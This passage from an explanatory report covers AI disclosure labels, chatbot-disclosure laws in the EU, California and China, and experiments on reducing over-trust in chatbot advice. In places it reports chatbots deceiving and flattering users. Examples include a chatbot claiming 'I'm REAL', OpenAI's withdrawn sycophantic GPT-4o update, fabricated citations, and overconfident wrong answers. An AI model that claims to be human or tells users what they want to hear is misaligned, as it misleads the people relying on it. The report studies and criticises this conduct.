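Labels seem to do little to reduce persuasion. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans messages about public policies, with labels attributing them to either AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages changed their views by about the same amount whichever label they saw. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result for advice on disputes. A reader can doubt a source's accuracy and still find its argument convincing, especially if the argument relies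 on few facts.

Labels that lower belief are useful only if they do so mainly for false content. Suppose a label makes readers 10 percentage points less likely to believe any post, and 900 of 1,000 labelled posts are true. The label would stop a typical reader from believing 10 false posts and 90 true ones. In signal detection terms, she would be more inclined to answer "false" but no better at telling true posts from false ones.

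Giving a reason for using AI may reduce the loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* also reviews a study by Li and Lu of AI-generated news images. People responded better when the news organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money or gave only a simple disclaimer. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

### Does an unlabelled post seem more genuine?

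Labelling some content can also change how people judge unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment, in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims that the images illustrated. But because people treated a label about an image's origin as evidence about the claim, they also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

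A missing label is some evidence that a person made a post, but how much depends on how often platforms label AI content. In 2025 the publication *Indicator* posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30%. The same year, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

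Suppose AI made 200 of the 1,000 posts in someone's feed. If the platform labels 30% of the AI posts, 60 will have a label. AI made 140 of the other 940 posts, or about 15%, so a missing label should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that AI made a post only from 20% to 15%. If the platform labelled 90%, AI would have made only 20 of the 820 unlabelled posts, and a missing label should lower the estimate to about 2%.

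Telling people about these gaps might stop them from reading too much into a missing label. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment to test this. All participants imagine a platform that automatically labels AI content, but only half are told that it can miss AI content and wrongly label human work. Everyone then judges whether the same four posts are accurate, trustworthy and likely to be AI-generated, and says whether they would share or check them.

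### The cost of admitting to AI use

Platforms could label more content if the people who posted it disclosed their use of AI, but disclosure can make others trust them less. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. The effect appeared for professors, managers, analysts and others. People trusted them even less when someone else exposed their use of AI.

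These results give people a reason not to disclose that they used AI if they are unlikely to be caught. A friend who tells a widow that a chatbot wrote his condolence letter will probably lose some of her goodwill, which he might have kept by saying nothing. A rule that depends on voluntary disclosure will therefore miss many of the cases that matter most. Watermarks and signed records don't depend on the user's honesty because the company's software adds them, but someone still has to check for them.

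The loss of trust is sometimes fair, for example when a student has presented a chatbot's reasoning as her own. But it seems excessive for an engineer who used a chatbot to correct the grammar in a report. A notice that describes what the AI did would help readers distinguish these cases better than a "made with AI" label.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

People who read a post usually see its label at the same time, but someone who talks to a companion app for hours may have seen the only notice days ago. Some laws therefore require the app to repeat the notice.

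Repeating a notice is most justified when people may be confused, as Wongbandue was after new messages pushed the notice off his screen. Under the Commission's guidelines, one prominent notice before the first conversation is enough in most cases, but reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier cases, such as when users are children, may be in distress, ask for health or financial advice, or could become attached to a companion chatbot. The guidelines also warn of "banner blindness", in which people see a notice so often that they stop noticing it.

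Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and the media, challenged the policy in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to assume that reminders significantly reduce risks for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". The man who felt guilty about leaving his companion app for a weekend already knew it was a program. Freire and colleagues likewise argue that knowing a chatbot is a program may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a human-like mind.

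Reminders could also hurt someone who opens a companion app because she has nobody to talk to, since she may feel worse when it reminds her that it isn't human. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo raises the more serious concern that stressing that a chatbot exists outside the human world might be dangerous for a suicidal person who wants to join it. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality.

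The argument that reminders do little for attached users is persuasive, because these users seldom believe the chatbot is human. It is a reasonable hypothesis that reminders cause harm, but one message cannot show what a reminder would have done. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may help in some contexts. They want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026).

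Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns users of a companion app to regular reminders, reminders only when they seem confused, or no reminders after the first notice. They could then measure loneliness and dependence for several weeks, as Fang and colleagues did. They would need to exclude people in crisis and watch participants closely for distress.

Both sides could support a rule that a chatbot must answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human. The answer would reach people when they are in doubt and wouldn't interrupt anyone else. Others would instead change how chatbots behave. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* argues that all chatbots could be less human-like by default without necessarily becoming less useful.

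### The European Union's rules

The main European rules on disclosure are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from deployers, which use them for professional purposes. It imposes four duties:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
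- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.
- Deployers must tell people when a system tries to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric traits.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

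The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026 but delayed only the marking duty for generative systems on the market before 2 August. Providers of those systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems. A company that breaches any of the four duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

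The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but they show how it reads the law. Under them, providers must make sure a chatbot discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused. Billie's "I'm REAL" would clearly fail this standard. An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract must also disclose who it is acting for.

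Much of what people read falls outside the duty to show a visible label. For example, a newspaper's AI-written summary needs no label if an editor has checked it and the publisher takes responsibility for it, but a self-published, AI-written book on climate change does need one if nobody competent has reviewed it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so the friend who sent the condolence letter has no duty to disclose the use of AI.

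The rules leave a larger gap in the case of the invented "mother of two". A review of a holiday flat is probably not text on a matter of public interest, so the owner may not have to label it. The chatbot's provider must still mark the text, but the couple will see no sign of this unless the booking site checks for the mark. Under the guidelines, platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but the AI Act does not make them responsible. A 60-word review would also be too short for a reliable watermark.

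A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet the duties on marking and labelling. The European Commission has judged it adequate, so companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance. Those that do not must show that their own methods are good enough. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers.

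According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's methods include signed, time-stamped metadata and a hidden watermark that is difficult to remove. Signatories promise to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when a user feeds marked material into their systems, according to a passage quoted by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media. They must also prohibit users from deliberately stripping the marks. These commitments should reduce accidental loss, but someone who wants to deceive people can still take a screenshot or rewrite the text.

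### California and China

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. It requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to disclose even when they think most people will realise the chatbot is AI.

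*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* sets stricter rules for users whom the company knows to be minors. The company must tell them that they are interacting with AI. During continuing conversations, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Few users may ever see this reminder, because many may use chatbots only briefly. Adults in the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, and a teenager who opens an app for 20 minutes at a time might not receive a reminder.

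SB 243 also requires companies to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. According to Plural (2025), people injured by a violation can sue, and companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. These reports could provide evidence of how often companies detect users in crisis, which most incident databases can't.

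Chinese law gives platforms more responsibility for labels than European law does. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require services that generate content to add visible labels in many cases and hidden marks in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these marks and tell users when content is known or suspected to be AI-generated. If platforms comply, users will be told about content that carries only a hidden mark, which European law does not ensure.

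A separate set of Chinese rules covers human-like AI services. China's internet regulator and four other government bodies published the final version on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and it took effect on 15 July. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules apply to services for the public that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style in continuing emotional interaction. That definition clearly covers a companion app like Rosa, but probably not a chatbot that only answers questions about tax forms.

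An earlier draft aimed to reduce addiction and other psychological harm, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It would have required regular pop-up notices that users were talking to AI and a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The break prompt could reduce heavy use even among people who already know they are talking to a program, but researchers would have to test whether it does.

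### Which duties have evidence behind them

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* state that disclosure should help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". The evidence that it does is much weaker than the evidence that people need help recognising AI.

| Duty | Where it applies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to AI | EU; California, if a reasonable person could be misled | Fairly good that people often can't tell without help; little that a notice reduces over-trust |
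| Answer truthfully when asked | EU, according to the guidelines | Individual cases, but no direct experiment |
| Repeat the reminder | California, for known minors; EU guidelines, in riskier contexts | No trial of long-term benefit or harm |
| Add hidden marks | EU; China | Good that software can detect them in long, unedited text; little about their effect on readers |
| Label AI content visibly | EU, for deepfakes and some texts; China | Labels reduce belief in false content, but also in true content; they have little effect on persuasion |

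The duty to tell people that they are talking to AI has the best support, because people often mistake AI for a human and can seldom correct that mistake on their own. The small experiment by Kober and colleagues also suggests that a warning can help people recognise an AI partner. Disclosure would not have helped the tenant, though, because she already knew she was talking to AI.

Disclosure can also be justified without evidence that it improves people's decisions. The users of r/ChangeMyView were entitled to know that they were debating with bots, whether or not knowing would have changed their minds. This argument supports telling people clearly once, and again whenever they ask. It gives much less support to reminders every few hours, which have to be justified by their effects on the people who receive them.

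## Tests of ways to reduce over-trust

The tenant who gave her landlord thirty days' notice needed a reason to doubt the particular answer she received. Designers can try to give users such a reason by changing how a chatbot words its answers, what appears beside them, or when users see them. They can also train users or change the model itself.

As with labels, a remedy should make people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times in 100. If an alarming warning makes users ignore a fifth of its answers at random, they avoid about two wrong answers but also miss about 18 right ones.

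Researchers often check only for overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people received advice from AI systems. Thirteen measured overreliance directly and eight measured underreliance, although some of the other experiments used newer measures that capture both. Seven studies found a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five found a negative one, and six found no clear effect.

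Three common remedies were among those with no effect: explanations that show similar examples, explanations that show which details of a case mattered most to the system, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Raees and Papangelis cite only one study for the last of these. The negative influences were mostly circumstances, such as a hard task or a bad first impression, rather than remedies.

### Wording that expresses doubt

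The tenant might have looked at her lease if the chatbot had begun its answer with "I'm not sure, but". *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an early experiment on such wording, in which 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The chatbot introduced some answers with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but") for one group, used impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but") for another, and expressed no doubt for the third. A fourth group worked without the chatbot.

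When the chatbot expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure", acceptance of wrong answers fell from 67% to 52% without changing acceptance of right answers. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a smaller effect. Participants who read "I'm not sure" did not rate the chatbot as more human-like, although DeVrio and colleagues had warned that such phrases can suggest a mind aware of its own limits.

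The separate results for right and wrong chatbot answers come from an exploratory analysis. Even with first-person doubt, people answered only 48% of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 65% for people who had no chatbot. People who saw impersonal doubt were also less accurate when the chatbot hedged on a correct answer (83%) than when it gave one plainly (95%). A chatbot therefore needs to hedge mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

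A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, so a chatbot could also mark which parts are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, again with half of the chatbot's answers wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw red shading behind the most uncertain words. A fourth group saw no information about uncertainty.

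| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I’m Not Sure, But…* | No expressed doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.8 |
| | Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 59.9% | 1.0 |
| | First-person doubt | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.2 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.9 |
| | One score per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.6 |
| | A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.9 |
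| | Shading of words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.0 |

None of the three displays improved accuracy. The shading made people agree with the chatbot more often overall, and the differences in d′ within this experiment could be due to chance. Shading may mislead because a model's uncertainty about which word to use differs from uncertainty about a fact. A model can give "grey" and "overcast" similar probabilities when both describe the same weather, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false statement.

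A different drawback of the diagram was that people seem to have used it instead of checking the answers. Those who saw it opened the chatbot's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who were shown no uncertainty, and made fewer web searches. Checking less would be reasonable if the diagram's scores were reliable, but the model produced them itself, and models are often overconfident about wrong answers.

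People also disagree about what a confidence score means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

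Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a single chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, such as a starting dose five times too high. High-confidence indicators raised ratings of accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Right answers were rated higher than wrong ones by about the same amount (3.78 versus 3.63). A high-confidence indicator on a wrong answer could therefore cancel out the small difference in ratings between right and wrong answers. The participants only rated the answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have acted on them.

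Better-calibrated wording might avoid this problem. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed software that rewrites a chatbot's answer so that it sounds as confident as the model's record justifies. The software first estimates how confident the original answer sounds, μ, and then corrects the estimate:

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

Here logit stretches the probabilities between 0 and 1 onto an unlimited scale, and σ converts them back. The researchers set w and b using earlier answers they know to be right or wrong. If w were 0.5 and b were −0.7, an answer that sounded 90% certain would get a corrected confidence of about 60%. The software then looks up phrases that convey roughly 60% confidence and has a language model work them into the answer.

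On three standard sets of questions, the method improved calibration by up to 58%. But language models, not people, judged how confident each phrase sounded. Readers may understand the phrases differently, as Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou found with Japanese hedges. Even wording that readers understand may not improve their own answers, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the reader something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), three clickable sources, both, or neither.

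The first two columns below show what people did. The last two are calculated from those results, assuming that the rate at which people accept right answers and the rate at which they accept wrong ones don't change with the chatbot's overall accuracy.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User correct if chatbot is right 50% of the time | User correct if chatbot is right 90% of the time |
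|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations and sources both made people accept more right answers, but explanations also made them accept more wrong ones, while sources made them accept fewer. Only sources, then, clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The best choice also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the calculated benefit is larger with explanations than with sources, because users gain more from accepting right answers than they lose from accepting wrong ones. The calculated benefit is largest when users get both.

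People accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The low scores are therefore a poor guide to how people handle everyday questions, but they are still useful for comparing the versions.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who did could find a conflict, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer for that reason. Others found an answer with links more credible, which would be a poor reason to trust it if the links were bad. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims, and a user who never opens the links won't notice.

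Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. One of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictions like this, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. A developer can't add contradictions on purpose, but software could look for them and point them out.

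Explanations seem to reduce over-trust most when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For the tenant, a useful explanation would have been "look for the clause headed 'Termination'". Three paragraphs on what tenancy law usually says would have made the answer more impressive but no easier to check against her lease.

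### Answering first, or waiting

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to make meals lower in carbohydrates with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

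Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive influence. But in 20 of the 22 studies in their review, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. These studies may therefore underestimate how much people rely on a chatbot that answers at once.

Designs that force people to think can also fail to reduce over-trust. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The experiment tested three such designs, and none reduced the bias that AI recommendations caused. They were least effective for people who dislike effortful thinking, who are also more likely to over-rely on AI. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that these designs can even worsen automation bias in some settings. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who will probably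 stop reading a prompt if they have to dismiss it many times a day.

Answering a question before seeing the chatbot's answer is most useful to people who know something relevant. A driver who has bought several cars can estimate the price of another before seeing a chatbot's estimate. A person who can't identify a rash can only guess, and may then become attached to the guess and reject a correct answer. For such users, a question about a missing fact might work better than being asked to answer first. The tenant could have answered "What does your lease say?" in a few minutes, and that would have corrected the error.

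### Chatbots that decline to answer

A chatbot can also prevent overreliance by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 questions right. If it declines 20 questions, including 12 it would have got wrong, the share of its answers that are right rises from 80% to 90%. But users lose eight correct answers and have to deal with all 20 questions in some other way.

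This calculation leaves out how people react when an AI withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. For one group, an AI adviser withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. The other group always received advice. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

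The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest switched in response to 53% of the advice if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38% if it had always given it. Everyone else switched in response to 68% and 73%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less of a burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice. When it always gave advice, they accepted less and less of it as the experiment went on.

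The silences reduced underreliance among people who were confident in their own skills, but the experiment could not measure overreliance because all of the AI's advice was sound. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would stay silent, although they told participants that it gave advice when its input would help. A real system that withholds its doubtful answers might have a stronger effect, but users might also assume that everything it does say is right, which would make its remaining errors more dangerous.

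### Showing writers what they have borrowed

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried to make writers aware of how much they take from a chatbot, because essays and letters rarely have a single right answer and the chatbot can't simply mark its doubtful parts. They first had 47 people write about a short story, and found that people who saw an AI suggestion wrote texts that resembled it more closely in wording and tone. The resemblance was strongest when the AI supplied a finished answer instead of an outline, but the two formats were used for different writing tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

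They then built an editor with a side panel that shows writers, as they type, how similar their draft is to any AI text they have used. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One tried to lower the similarity bars by rewriting. Another looked at the bars and concluded, "I could rely more on it".

That second reaction is not necessarily a failure, because the panel measures how much users borrow from the AI, and borrowing can be sensible. Copying a correct date is not overreliance, but accepting a false claim is, even if the student rewrites it in entirely new words. The trial had four users and did not check whether their texts were accurate, so it shows that such a panel can make people think about their use of AI, but not that it improves what they write.

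### Training users

Training could help people who don't know when to doubt a chatbot. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people's reliance on a model depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A course that teaches only that chatbots make mistakes addresses people's views of the model's accuracy but not their views of their own.

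In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial that revealed errors in AI advice and helped people judge their own performance. People who overrated themselves had tended to reject good advice, and the tutorial helped them rely on the AI more appropriately. But it may have made reliance less appropriate among people who underrated themselves, perhaps because learning that they were doing better than they thought led them to dismiss advice they still needed.

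A single course for everyone may therefore shift some people's trust in the wrong direction. Practice with immediate feedback is more promising, since each person learns from their own mistakes. It may have helped some of Shaw and Nave's participants, although they were also paid for correct answers. Lessons about particular errors will become outdated when a company replaces its model. The habit of asking what information a chatbot hasn't been given, such as a lease or a medical history, should stay useful for longer.

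### Changing the model

Interface designs and courses rely on users to make up for the chatbot's faults. Developers could instead train the chatbot to flatter less, or to claim less often that it has feelings and a human life.

Removing such claims changes how people see a chatbot but may not improve their decisions much. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were less sad to end conversations with colder versions. In short experiments, however, human-like design had little effect on trust. Developers who want to prevent attachment therefore have good reason to stop a chatbot from saying that it missed someone, but they should probably try other changes first if they want fewer people to believe wrong advice, such as on taxes.

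Flattery affects advice more directly, because a flattering model changes its answer to suit the user. Developers need to test for it with users who are right as well as users who are mistaken. If a test counts only how often a model agrees with mistaken users, a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score, even though it would also tell people who were right that they were wrong.

Companies have begun to test for some of these problems. OpenAI said in its 2025 announcement on sensitive conversations that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to its automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Researchers at Google DeepMind helped to develop AnthroBench. Anthropic checked whether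 one of its scoring models favoured risky replies.

All of these tests examine what the model writes. A company that defines good behaviour, trains its model towards it and grades the result can show that the model follows the definition, but not that users become less dependent. OpenAI's definition also leaves room for human-like language. In its example of a good reply to a user who prefers the chatbot to people, the chatbot claims a feeling by saying it is glad the user enjoys talking to it, and then says that it should add to human company, not replace it.

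### Whether caution costs customers

Several of these remedies make a chatbot less pleasant to use. In the experiment on wording, people who read "I'm not sure" made better decisions but were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no expression of doubt). Participants disliked the most effective forms of cognitive forcing, and people rate flattering advice more highly than critical advice. If only one company adopts such a remedy, it could lose customers to a rival whose chatbot answers at once and sounds sure.

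In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. It later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. But when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users complained that the new model was colder, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

One reply is that misplaced trust is also bad for business, because customers leave when they discover a chatbot has misled them. Warren and colleagues told participants afterwards whether the answer they had seen was right. Trust fell by about 1.4 points on the five-point scale when the answer was wrong, but rose by only about half a point when it was right. It no longer made a difference whether the answer had come with sources, a confidence label or neither. An interviewee who imagined a chatbot being confidently wrong said,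 "I would probably not use AI again".

This gives companies a reason to be careful mainly where users find out about mistakes. A programmer whose code crashes knows within minutes and can try a competitor's model the same afternoon. If a chatbot wrongly assures a woman that a quarrel was all her sister's fault, she may never find out, and may recommend the chatbot to friends. Lawsuits add a cost that doesn't depend on each customer noticing, but they usually follow serious harm and take years. Companies therefore have much less commercial reason to reduce over-trust in advice on relationships, beliefs and other matters that users can't easily check, so more of the pressure would have to come from outside tests or legal duties.
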